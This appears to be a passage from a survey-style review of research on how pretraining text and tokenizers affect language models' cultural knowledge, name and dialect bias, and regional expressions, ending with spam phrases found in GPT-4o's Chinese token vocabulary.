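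The Camellia result does not necessarily contradict the Arabic study, in which the models with the largest Arabic vocabularies did worst. The Arabic result concerned only names that are a single token, while Camellia's averages over all the entities and measures preference instead of recognition. More importantly, the Camellia team treat the vocabulary mainly as a clue to the training data, since a language that is common in the tokenizer's training text is usually common in the model's too. Qwen's advantage in Chinese may therefore have little to do with how its tokenizer splits words.

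Several of the same researchers were able to examine training text directly in a study of Russian and Ukrainian food, *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues, 2025). They asked models which country a dish came from, using 1,147 dishes in Russian and 823 in Ukrainian. The models too often named a country associated with the language of the question. The researchers traced this to text that mentions dishes together with the wrong countries and to writing that mixes Russian and Ukrainian. Because these errors come from associations in the training text, they could arise even if every dish had its own token.

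## Food and clothing generated for 110 cultures

The Arabic and Asian tests gave models a gap to fill or an item to find, so they can't show what a model writes when it isn't given a local dish. Naous and Xu also had to count words in a public substitute for the models' training text. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* by letting a model finish a sentence freely, then searching its training text.

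Li and colleagues used OLMo-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also published its training corpus, Dolma. For each of 110 cultures, they had OLMo continue prompts such as "My neighbor is Malaysian. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". For clothing, the second sentence ended with "is probably wearing". They collected 300 completions per culture on each topic, 100 each with "he", "she" and "my neighbor". A second model then picked out 2,370 distinct foods and 1,002 distinct garments, which Li and colleagues call *symbols*.

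### How MEMOED links a dish to a culture

If OLMo writes "biryani" for an Indian neighbour, it may have learned the link from documents about Indian food. Li and colleagues built a method called MEMOED, short for "memorization from pretraining document", to check this. It works as follows for a symbol and a culture:

1. Find the documents in Dolma that contain both the symbol and the name of the country or nationality.
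2. Measure how close together the two come in each document, in tokens and in sentences.
3. Compute the document's signal-to-noise ratio, which shows how far it concentrates on this culture:

$$d_{\text{SNR}} = \log_2\frac{\text{mentions of this culture}}{\text{mentions of all other cultures} + \epsilon}$$

4. Accept the document if the ratio is at least 0 and the two names come within 2,048 tokens of each other, the longest stretch OLMo processes at once. If the ratio is between −1 and 0, accept it only if they are at most two sentences apart.
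5. Divide the number of accepted documents by the number of all documents that contain the symbol. The result is the *contribution score*.
6. Repeat this for every culture for which OLMo wrote the symbol, and compute each culture's z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average. A culture with a z-score of at least 2.6 counts as having *memorised* the symbol.

The small constant ε only prevents division by zero. A symbol counts as "memorised" for a culture if OLMo generated it for that culture and the training text associates the two unusually strongly. The model need not have reproduced any passage from that text.

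Here is how biryani might go through these steps, with invented counts. A recipe page mentions India six times and other cultures three times, so its ratio is log₂(6/3) = 1, and it counts towards India if "biryani" appears close enough to a mention of India. A restaurant guide mentions India three times and other cultures five times, so its ratio is −0.74, and it counts only if India and biryani are mentioned within two sentences of each other. A news digest mentions India once and other cultures eight times, so its ratio is −3, and MEMOED discards it.

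If the contribution score were 30% for India, 8% for Pakistan, 4% for Bangladesh and 1% for each of 17 other cultures, the average would be 2.95% and the standard deviation 6.4 percentage points. India's z-score would then be 4.2 and Pakistan's 0.8. In the real data, Li and colleagues report a z-score of 3.86 for biryani, so the dish counts as memorised for India, but "roast turkey" does not count as memorised.

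To check the results, Li and colleagues asked 257 people living in the United States, each born in one of eight countries, whether symbols were typical of their culture. The participants' answers agreed fairly well with MEMOED for clothing (a weighted F1 of 0.845) and less well for food (0.670). Perfect agreement was unlikely because MEMOED also picks up ordinary items that the text associates with a place, such as business suits for Japan.

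MEMOED handles shared dishes badly. A z-score measures how far one culture stands out from the others, so two cultures with equally strong ties to a dish lower each other's scores. Both can reach the 2.6 threshold only if OLMo generated the dish for at least 16 cultures. If it generated the dish for six or seven, no culture can reach the threshold. For five or fewer, a separate rule allows only the highest-scoring culture to qualify.

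### Four kinds of association

Li and colleagues sort what OLMo wrote into four kinds of association between symbol and culture.

| Association | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | The training text ties the symbol to this culture | Kimono for Japan, biryani for India |
| Diffuse | OLMo wrote the symbol for at least 55 of the 110 cultures | Rice, chicken, jeans, shirt |
| Cross-culture generalisation | The symbol is memorised for one culture, but OLMo wrote it for another | Kimono for Korea |
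| Weak association generalisation | The symbol is a vaguer version of a memorised one, or contains generic items | Robe (from kimono), black t-shirt |

To find the vaguer versions, they asked an instruction-tuned OLMo to define each memorised symbol and looked for other symbols that matched the definition. If the model defines a kimono as a type of robe, "robe" counts as a generalisation from "kimono". Such a match is weak evidence about where the word came from, since "robe" is a common English word that OLMo could easily have written even if its training data had never mentioned kimonos.

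The cross-culture category contains both mistakes and correct answers. A kimono is the wrong garment for a Korean neighbour, whose traditional garment is the hanbok. But the category also includes biryani for Pakistan and the hijab for Saudi Arabia, because MEMOED assigns biryani to India and the hijab to Iran.

Li and colleagues suspect that symbols spread between cultures that often appear in the same documents. They examined four symbols and found that documents containing "kimono", Japan and South Korea were mostly about fashion, art and Asian culture, while those linking "hijab" to Iran and Saudi Arabia were about women's rights and politics. A model could plausibly learn a loose link between kimonos and Korea from such text, but four examples are too few to show how often this happens.

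### Many specific dishes but few specific answers

Nearly half of the distinct foods OLMo generated were memorised for some culture, but it generated most of these rarely. The table shows each kind's share of distinct symbols and its share of responses.

| Association | Food: symbols (%) | Food: responses (%) | Clothing: symbols (%) | Clothing: responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse (generic items) | 4 | 79 | 11 | 91 |
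| Memorised | 46 | 4.1 | 26 | 0.8 |
| Cross-culture | – | 11 | – | 4 |
| Weak, from memorised symbols | 31 | 5 | 32 | 3 |
| Weak, from generic items | 8 | 0.1 | 33 | 0.2 |

The symbol columns don't count cross-culture symbols separately because each one is memorised for some other culture. Just 98 generic foods make up 79% of the food responses. When OLMo wrote a memorised dish, almost three times out of four the dish was memorised for a different culture from the one it was writing about, although MEMOED's trouble with shared dishes inflates that figure.

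The averages hide large differences between cultures. Memorised dishes made up about 42% of the food responses for Mexico, nearly 30% for India, 11.5% for China and none for Trinidad and Tobago. Even for the United States, one of the most frequently mentioned countries in Dolma, 96% of the clothing responses were generic.

Some of those generic answers are realistic, because the prompt is about what a neighbour is *probably* wearing, and most people in most countries wear a shirt and trousers. Li and colleagues accept that such answers aren't necessarily wrong but object that they are uninformative. A prompt about a wedding or a festival would be a harder test of whether OLMo can name the local clothes.

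Li and colleagues argue that generic items dominate because they are frequent. By their measure, almost every generic garment is at least 1,000 times as frequent in Dolma as the memorised ones. The measure averages one ratio for each memorised garment, so the rarest garments raise it the most. A generic garment 10 times as frequent as one memorised garment and 10,000 times as frequent as another gets an average of 5,005. The gap is surely large, but a typical memorised garment may be closer in frequency to the generic ones than the figure of 1,000 suggests.

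More frequent generic items also appeared for more cultures, with rank correlations of 0.55 for clothing and 0.52 for food. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) When Li and colleagues measured frequency by the number of documents containing each item, the correlation for food was only 0.36.

OLMo might write "rice" because it never learned the local dish, or because it learned the dish but is more likely to produce the common word. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, separated these possibilities for mythology. They asked 18 open models from eight families to name the figure who fills a given role, such as the sun god, in ten traditions. On average, the models were right 67% of the time when they chose from a list of the ten traditions' names for that role, but 26%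 of the time when they had to write the name themselves. Even Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest, dropped from 95% to 43%.

The models therefore seem to recognize many names that they don't produce. The true gap is probably smaller, though, because the scoring accepts only one answer. For the supreme sky god of the Norse, the accepted answer is Thor, although Chelombitko and colleagues note that the chief sky god is Odin. A model that writes "Odin" gets no credit, but a model choosing from the list can't lose credit this way because Odin isn't an option. The errors also differ from OLMo's. When a model answered all five wordings of a question wrongly, its answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, so the models weren't repeatedly giving one famous name instead of the right one, as may happen with "rice".

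### Frequent and rare cultures

OLMo tends to have memorised more symbols for cultures that are mentioned in more Dolma documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. For food, 97 of the 110 cultures have at least one memorised symbol, and the average is about 11. For clothing, only 45 have any, and the average is about two.

Li and colleagues give figures for four countries that show how loose the relationship is:

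| Country | Documents (millions) | Memorised foods |
|---|---|---|
| China | 173.2 | 58 |
| Mexico | 60.3 | 57 |
| New Zealand | 31.4 | 0 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 2.6 | 0 |

Mexico has about a third as many documents as China but almost as many memorised foods. New Zealand has twelve times as many documents as Trinidad but no more memorised foods. The number of memorised foods may depend more on how much people write about a country's food than on how much they write about the country overall. English-language text probably contains far more about Mexican food than about New Zealand food, much of which is also British or Australian.

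The method also produces some of the correlation. The contribution score doesn't adjust for how often a culture is mentioned, and a country that appears in ten times as many documents will appear in more documents alongside almost any dish. Frequently mentioned cultures therefore pass the threshold more easily, even for dishes that OLMo has learned equally well. An independent list of each culture's dishes would avoid this problem. The human judgments are the closest thing to such a list, but they cover only eight cultures, and people judged only what OLMo had generated.

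The result held under some changes. With a threshold of 2 instead of 2.6, the correlations were 0.69 for food and 0.57 for clothing. With a newer version of the model, OLMo-7B-0424, they were 0.83 and 0.59, but that check used only ten cultures per topic, half from among those with the most distinct symbols and half from among those with the fewest. Choosing from the extremes tends to raise a correlation.

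OLMo also tended to use symbols from frequent cultures when writing about rare ones. The more food-related documents a culture had, the more often OLMo wrote its memorised foods for other cultures, with a correlation of 0.72. For clothing, the correlation was 0.76. Frequent cultures have more memorised symbols, which would produce some of this pattern even if OLMo did not otherwise favour them. Responses for rarer cultures contained more foods from other cultures (a correlation of −0.52), but the relationship was very weak for clothing (−0.10).

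For Trinidad, 63% of the food responses were generic and 19% were dishes that MEMOED assigns to other cultures, including chow mein (China) and channa (Pakistan). Channa is an excellent answer, though, because these curried chickpeas are the filling of doubles, Trinidad's best-known street food, which goes back to Indian immigrants. OLMo may have guessed well or may have learned this from a few documents, but MEMOED counts channa as a borrowed dish either way.

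### Token counts, spellings and other models

Li and colleagues used OLMo's tokenizer to measure distances within documents, but they didn't control for how many tokens each symbol takes. A frequent word like "shirt" is very likely a single token, while "cheongsam" is probably several. Some of the advantage they attribute to frequency in the training text could come from the tokenizer, since a string can gain probability just from being one token. Comparing symbols that are equally frequent in Dolma but split into different numbers of tokens could help separate the two effects.

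OLMo chose each token from the 50 most likely, which could also have excluded rare dishes whose first token ranked lower. This limit probably had little effect, because choosing from the top 20 or 80 tokens gave largely the same symbols.

The document counts are also rough. *LMEnt* (2025), a project that labels every mention of an entity in a training corpus, points out that string searches miss the same information when it is worded differently. For instance, a search for "keffiyeh" won't find "kufiya". String searches also can't distinguish the country of Georgia from the American state. Similarly, counts of Djedida in Arabic text include every use of the word "new".

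The evidence on memorised dishes comes entirely from two versions of OLMo-7B, a small 2024 model, largely because few developers publish their training text. OLMo-7B hadn't been through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. That training could also change cultural output, since *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) found cultural markers in 65% of sampled pretraining text but only 12% of instruction data and under 1% of reasoning data.

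Studies of other cultural knowledge also find that frequency matters. In *From Facts to Folklore* (2025), six models were more accurate on more popular Bengali terms. When the models had context, though, they were slightly less accurate on the most popular fifth of terms than on the next fifth, a drop also seen with Arabic place names.

How often a fact appears in one language only partly explains whether a model knows it in that language, because the model can also learn it from another. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds many correct answers about facts that are rare in the language of the question, and attributes them to transfer from English. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025) studied four non-Anglophone cultures and found that cultural knowledge transfers in both directions between English and high-resource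 languages, but mostly in one direction, to English, for low-resource languages. They suggest that knowledge transfers more easily if it is more frequent in the training text.

### Changing the text and training again

All of this evidence is correlational. Showing that the training text causes the difference requires retraining the model on different text with the same tokenizer.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) further trained a small English model on several versions of a 60-billion-token Persian corpus. They then tested it on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%.

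| Persian text used in training | Accuracy in Persian (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0 |
| Full corpus | 46.6 |
| Without sentences that mention a fact's subject and answer together | 40.0 |
| Without any sentence that mentions a subject | 32.4 |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2 |

Removing every sentence about the subjects lowered the score by 14.2 points, while removing a similar amount of unrelated text didn't lower it. All the models had the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't explain the difference.

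Removing only the sentences with both subject and answer lowered performance less than half as much. Oji and colleagues think the model also learns from documents that mention the two in separate sentences. MEMOED allows for this by accepting names up to 2,048 tokens apart if the document concentrates on the culture. But *Rewriting History* (2025), which also changed the training documents and retrained, found that co-occurrence helps models learn facts but doesn't fully explain what they learn. Counting documents that mention a dish and a country together may therefore miss some of how a model learns the link.

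Oji and colleagues also compared globally known subjects with subjects rooted in the Persian-speaking world. Both kinds are about equally frequent in the Persian corpus, but the Persian subjects are about 690 times rarer in the English one. The researchers tested the model that had seen no Persian sentences about any of the subjects. Of the facts it got right in English, it also got 41.5% of the general ones right in Persian, but only 25.0% of the Persian-related ones. This fits the idea that rarity in English limits transfer, but the 25.0% is uncertain because the published percentages imply that it rests on about 24 facts, of which the model got six right. The model may also have guessed many of those 24 in English, since its English accuracy on Persian-related facts was 21.1%, close to chance.

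An experiment within a single language comes closer to the prompts about neighbours. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026, *MAPLE*) trained models from scratch on English-language news from Africa, America, Asia and Europe, using the same tokenizer and 41.9 billion training tokens each time. Models trained on one continent's news predicted that continent's articles better than those from elsewhere. Leaving a continent out of the mixture made the model worse at predicting that continent's news, and labelling articles with their web address, country and continent didn't make up for the missing text. Differences between languages can't explain this result, because everything was in English. But the experiment tested prediction of whole news articles, and a model might do worse on Nigerian news mainly because it hasn't seen the names of Nigerian politicians.

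Adding cultural text to the training data can also help. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes a test in which developers added synthetic cultural and regional material to a late training phase of 10 billion tokens. Scores rose on three benchmarks of regional knowledge, including one for Indonesia and one for Turkey. Some of the improvement may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, which appeared in both the synthetic material and the benchmarks.

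None of these experiments tested what a retrained model writes when it can answer freely. Researchers could add documents about Trinidadian food to Dolma, retrain OLMo with the same tokenizer and repeat the prompt about the neighbour's dinner. If doubles and callaloo then replaced rice and chicken, the added text would have to be the cause.

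## Personal names and dialects within English

The Arabic and Asian comparisons involved different languages, and often different scripts. Comparing names or dialects within English removes both differences. The names Emily and Lakisha, for instance, use the same alphabet, start with a capital letter and fit into the same sentences.

Researchers often swap first names in this way to test for discrimination. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) analysed over 2 million emails in which models accepted or rejected job applicants whose race was indicated only by their first name, and found that the models tended to favour White applicants. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), a similar study of job recommendations, acknowledges that some of the disparities it found may reflect how common the names are in training data. Rare names also tend to take more tokens. A difference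 in how a model treats two names could therefore come from the groups people associate with them, how common they are or how the tokenizer splits them.

### Rare names and single tokens

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, measured how much these factors overlap for 3,757 US first names. They labelled each name with the race and gender most common among people who have it, and counted how often it appears in public reconstructions of the training text of four models from 2018 and 2019. The table gives their counts for English Wikipedia, which is part of the training text of Google's BERT, and the share of names that are a single token in BERT's vocabulary.

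| Group | Median count in Wikipedia | Single token in BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 61.9 |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56.3 |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 33.1 |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 32.9 |
| White women | 5,968 | 30.8 |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 21.8 |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 12.2 |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8.1 |

The eight groups rank in the same order in both columns. Across individual names, the rank correlation between a name's frequency and whether it was a single token was 0.84 for BERT and 0.63 to 0.79 for the other models.

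Wolfe and Caliskan also tested whether models process rare names differently. They took 1,000 Reddit comments that mention someone called Taylor, replaced "Taylor" with each of the other names, and compared the models' vectors for each name. In all four models, the vectors of rarer names changed less from one comment to the next. Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the models had overfitted these names, meaning that they relied too heavily on the few contexts where the names appeared in training. But that conclusion also depended on how far the vectors moved from their starting point, and Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in that measurement. After the correction, the distance no longer correlated significantly with name frequency. The vectors of rare names still seem to vary less with context, but overfitting is now only one possible reason.

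Wolfe and Caliskan's result on bias is also fragile. In BERT, rarer minority names were closer to unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 when they used a list of 25 words. With a list of eight words, the correlation was −0.02.

### Separating token count from race and gender

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the effects of a name's demographic associations from those of its tokenization. They sorted 686 first names into 24 groups of up to 30 names each, by four races or ethnicities, two genders, and whether BERT's tokenizer splits the name into one, two or three tokens. This let them compare Black women's single-token names with either Black women's three-token names or White women's single-token names.

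The researchers tested the names on multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the right answer shouldn't depend on anyone's name. They generated millions of questions with new wrong answers and recorded, for each name, how often the model chose a wrong answer containing a given word. When the person was called Nichelle, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457, or 3.4%. Each name had a list of 736 such rates, one per word.

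An and Rudinger then checked whether they could tell one group's lists from another's. They averaged three random lists from each group and assigned every name to the group with the closer average. If the model treated two groups alike, about half the names would be assigned correctly. With BERT, nearly all of them were, for almost every pair of groups. BERT therefore treated Black and White women's single-token names differently, which token count can't explain. It also treated Black women's names differently depending on their token count, which race and gender can't explain. One exception was Asian men's and women's single-token names, which were indistinguishable. The results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, were similar but weaker.

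An and Rudinger didn't control for how frequent the names were, which could produce what looks like an effect of having one token. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) compared very frequent names with very rare ones and found that frequency still affected GPT-2's predictions after further training on a similar task. An and Rudinger's two-token and three-token names had similar frequencies, so comparing those two groups better isolates the effect of token count, although three-token names are usually longer too.

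The test also doesn't show how large the differences are or whom they favour. A tiny difference is enough for perfect separation if it is consistent.

An and Rudinger tried to remove the differences by training BERT on a much larger question set in which names from every group appeared equally often. This reduced the differences only a little, which suggests that they come mostly from pretraining.

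### Half a million names in newer tokenizers

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked 497,583 first names against the tokenizers of 12 models, including GPT-5, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Only 23,095 of the names are a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 are a single token in all 12. Among 7,469 common names with a clear racial and gender association, 64.8% of White men's names are a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 35.1% of White women's, 25.2% of Black men's and 12.1% of Black women's.

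The gaps remained when Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for a name's length and for how many people have it. The odds of being a single token were 3.4 times as high for men's names as for women's, and 0.42 times as high for Black names as for White ones. But the adjustment relies mainly on counts of Florida voters, while a tokenizer depends on how often a string appears in text. Wolfe and Caliskan found that men's names are much more frequent in text than women's. A name like Grant also appears in text as a surname and an ordinary word. Adjusting for frequency in text would probably shrink the gaps considerably.

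To see whether the split matters inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei formed 200 pairs of names. The names in each pair came from the same racial and gender group and had similar lengths and numbers of bearers, but one was a single token and the other was two or three. They gave models a short description of a fellowship applicant, job applicant, patient or borrower, ending with "In one adjective, [name] seems". A model computes its answer in a series of layers, and they read the probabilities of a few adjectives from one of the middle layers. For the fellowship, "excellent" raised a name's score and "lacking" lowered it. They set up the measurement with half the pairs and tested it on the other half.

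In Qwen3-4B, single-token names scored 0.15 to 0.37 higher on all four tasks, on a scale that scores adjectives from −5 to 5. The differences were at most 0.026 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.004 in Ministral-3B, so the positive average across the three models comes almost entirely from Qwen.

The advantage often reversed in the models' final output. In a wider comparison, seven of eight models gave the more favourable adjectives for hiring to the names that the tokenizer had *split*. Since users see only the output, these results don't show that a single-token name helps an applicant. Nayeem and Rafiei also acknowledge that they couldn't observe how often each name appeared in pretraining, so frequency may still explain some of the differences.

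### Dialects that need more tokens and dialects that need fewer

Unlike a name, a dialect can change the grammar and spelling of a whole sentence. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) compared standard American English with five other varieties, using pairs of texts with the same meaning. Some pairs consist of a tweet in African American English and a person's rewrite of it in standard English. The others come from *Multi-VALUE* (2022), a program that applies a dialect's grammatical rules to standard text. It can turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying".

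Elle checked the pairs with a model that represents a text's meaning as a vector. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the program's dialect versions scored at least 0.98 against their originals and the tweets scored 0.92, while unrelated texts averaged 0.41.

Elle ran the texts through seven tokenizers. The GPT-5, GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, T5's uses Unigram and BERT's uses WordPiece. In all seven, the tweets in African American English had higher fertility than the standard versions, by an average of 0.07 tokens per word, or about seven extra tokens in a 100-word message. Spelling explains at least some of the difference, since "building" may be one token while "buildin'" takes three.

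On the program's texts, Appalachian English needed the most tokens, followed by African American English and Chicano English, which many Mexican Americans speak. All three needed more than standard English, while Indian English needed fewer and Singaporean English the fewest. All seven tokenizers produced the same order, so it probably comes from the dialects and not from any one algorithm. Singaporean English often leaves out short words such as "is" and "the", and a sentence with fewer words usually takes fewer tokens.

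Elle points out that this order roughly matches the incomes of the groups who speak each dialect in the United States. With only five dialects, the match could easily be a coincidence, and the missing words are a simpler explanation. Someone writing in Singaporean English would pay slightly less per message than someone writing the same thing in standard English.

### Accuracy doesn't follow token count

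Elle also gave eight models 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, planning and programming, in both standard and African American English. The table shows their accuracy when they could reason step by step.

| Model | Standard (%) | African American (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 92.3 | 87.9 | −4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | −3.4 |
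| Qwen 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | −4.4 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | −4.2 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | −5.7 |

Every model did worse in African American English. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they all still lost between 2.1 and 5.2 points.

African American English takes more tokens and gets lower accuracy, which on its own would fit the idea that extra tokens lower accuracy. Indian and Singaporean English are a better test because they take fewer tokens. Elle didn't measure accuracy for them, but Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) did in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*. They used the *Multi-VALUE* program to rewrite the questions from three benchmarks in dialect. The table combines their results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, with Elle's measurements.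 Of the questions a model answered correctly in standard English, the last two columns show how many it got wrong in the dialect.

| Dialect | Tokens compared with standard English | Perplexity ratio | Mistral 7B: answers lost (%) | GPT-4o mini: answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | More | 1.46 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Appalachian | More (highest) | 2.10 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| African American | More | 3.13 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
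| Indian | Fewer | 3.99 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Singaporean | Fewer (lowest) | 4.92 | 11.8 | 7.7 |

Fewer tokens do not always mean higher accuracy. Singaporean English needs the fewest tokens, yet all three models that Pan and colleagues tested lost the most accuracy on it in all three benchmarks. The measure somewhat exaggerates the losses, because a model that guessed right the first time may guess wrong the second time, but this applies to every dialect.

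Perplexity tracks accuracy much better. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and the ratio divides a dialect text's perplexity by that of its standard version. A ratio of 4.92 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had about five times as many equally likely tokens to choose from. Having fewer tokens raises the ratio a little, because the same total surprise is spread over fewer tokens. If a standard text has 4 bits of surprise per token and the dialect version drops 10% of the tokens, none of which carried any surprise, perplexity rises by a factor of only 1.4. Most of the Singaporean figure must therefore come from unfamiliar grammar.

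Pan and colleagues also tested grammatical rules one at a time and looked closely at three: using "it" for "there" (as in "It's a problem with the car"), leaving out "is" before a noun phrase, and using "y'all". Each rule accounted for at least 45% of the dialect's total loss in accuracy on the questions where it applied. "There" and "it" are so common that each is almost certainly a single token, and leaving out "is" removes one. Grammar can therefore lower accuracy without adding any tokens.

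Retraining gives more direct evidence of the effect of training data. *Multi-VALUE* tested RoBERTa on questions about a passage and found that its score fell by 18.9% for Singaporean English but only 0.3% for Chicano English. Training the model on dialect versions of the questions improved its results for every dialect except Chicano English, where it had little to gain. The tokenizer stayed the same, so the improvement came from the change in training data.

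The comparison across dialects depends heavily on one program. It changes Chicano texts very little, which may be the main reason models score well on them, and it uses uncommon rules more often than speakers do. The gaps could be different in real writing. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models lost more accuracy on African American English written by people than on the program's version.

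### Reading one character at a time

Elle tried to remove the tokenizer's influence by splitting the reasoning problems into single characters for nine models. The accuracy gap between standard and African American English widened in five models and narrowed in four, so changing how words are split at the time of use doesn't close the gap. But the models had been trained on ordinary tokens, so the way the tokenizer split each dialect could still have affected what they learned about it. Ruling that out would require training new models with a different tokenizer.

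The small effect of typos is another reason to doubt that extra tokens are the main problem. African American English lowered the models' accuracy by about 3.1 points, while random typos, odd capitalisation and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.2 points. One kind of typo deleted 15% of the characters, which must break up far more words than dialect spelling does.

Elle also compared what a model would learn from each version of a problem by computing each text's gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model's numbers. The gradients for two versions of the same problem had a similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two different problems in standard English. Elle concludes that a change of dialect can alter what a model learns more than a change of subject. The comparison may overstate this, because all the problems come from a few benchmarks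 and often share a template, which makes unrelated problems look alike.

Later training doesn't seem to correct the gap reliably. Elle tested ten reward models, which score answers during that training, on the same answers with each problem written in standard English and in African American English. On average, the models scored answers slightly higher when programming problems were in standard English and when logic and planning problems were in African American English.

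### Rewriting that removes regional expressions

A model can interpret a regional expression correctly and still remove it when someone asks for help with an email. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English. They used five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to rewrite each text under three instructions, then searched the results for 108 expressions typical of the non-American varieties.

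When the instruction was to make the text more professional and grammatically correct, 53.1% of these expressions disappeared. The rate was 71.5% for politeness markers such as "kindly" and "respected sir", 56.3% for grammatical constructions such as "discuss about", and 37.1% for vocabulary such as "prepone", which means to move something to an earlier time. Some of these removals are what the instruction asked for, since many editors would call "discuss about" an error.

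The study's headline figure is much lower, at 10.26% across all three instructions. The collection has only 624 of these expressions in 1,490 texts, so many texts must contain none, and these are apparently averaged in as having lost nothing. The 53.1% is therefore a better guide to how often an expression is lost when a text contains one.

Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the average loss by 29%. By the averaged measure, Mistral-7B removed the most (20.5%) and Qwen3-8B the least (3.5%). But Qwen3-8B's versions were also the furthest from the originals in meaning, so its low rate doesn't necessarily mean it edits better.

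Navneet and colleagues didn't test tokenizers or count tokens, but their results give little reason to blame the tokenizer. Politeness markers such as "kindly" disappeared about twice as often as regional vocabulary such as "prepone." Yet "kindly" is common enough that most tokenizers probably have a single token for it, while "prepone" is more likely to be split. Changing the instruction also preserved some of the expressions with the same tokenizer, so the models could evidently write them. The models had probably learned from their training to associate professional English with other wording.

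## Spam phrases in GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary

A language model can handle a phrase poorly even when the phrase has its own token. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new tokenizer, whose vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens is public. The same day, Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton University, posted a script on GitHub that lists the longest Chinese tokens in the vocabulary. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three of the 100 longest were common enough for everyday conversation. The others were phrases from gambling and pornography, and the longest meant "free Japanese porn video to watch".

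In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had native speakers label the Chinese phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Many phrases look harmless, so the labellers checked unclear ones on Google. "Green grass", for example, refers to a well-known pornographic app. The labellers classed 773 entries with at least three Chinese characters as polluted. Of these, 459 concerned gambling and 219 sexual content. The other 95 included video sites, unofficial game servers and oddities such as "leave something for the master".

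The share of polluted entries is less certain than the count. Zhang and colleagues report that 46.6% of entries with three or more characters are polluted, which implies about 1,660 entries of that length. But a screenshot of their labelling tool lists only 923, which would make the share 84%.

### Why byte-pair encoding rewards spam

Byte-pair encoding counts how often a string occurs, regardless of how many people wrote it. Spammers insert advertisements into unrelated websites so that search engines will index them, as MIT Technology Review explains. Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news page with such advertising in mC4, a collection of web text. Most of the page was normal, but the name of one gambling game appeared 67 times, at the top and bottom.

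A thousand such pages would contain the name 67,000 times, so it would outrank a phrase that 50,000 people had each written once. Even a single document can add tokens to a vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several long tokens of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, to one document that repeats a Latin placeholder text to show how long variable names can be in Java.

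A phrase must also be repeated exactly to become a long token. Advertisements repeat the same characters, while ordinary writers vary their wording. The polluted phrases made up only about 2.1% of the Chinese text in mC4, so if the text used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer was similar, a little spam produced a large share of the longest entries. Official slogans are also repeated exactly. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) mentions "socialism with Chinese characteristics" as a prominent entry that isn't spam, and takes it as a sign that much of GPT-4o's training data came from state-controlled media. One slogan is weak evidence for that, since fixed phrases will always be overrepresented among long tokens.

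Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Problematic Tokens* that the available Chinese text contained so much spam because large companies in mainland China hold most of the valuable text and block web crawlers, while gambling and pornography sites outside the mainland allow them.

Cai told MIT Technology Review that the English tokens "seem fine", but that doesn't show that the English text was cleaner. Most tokenizers can't merge across spaces, so even heavily repeated English spam would leave only single words in the vocabulary, and those also appear in ordinary text. A ten-letter English token is usually a long word, such as "university". Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole phrase can become one token.

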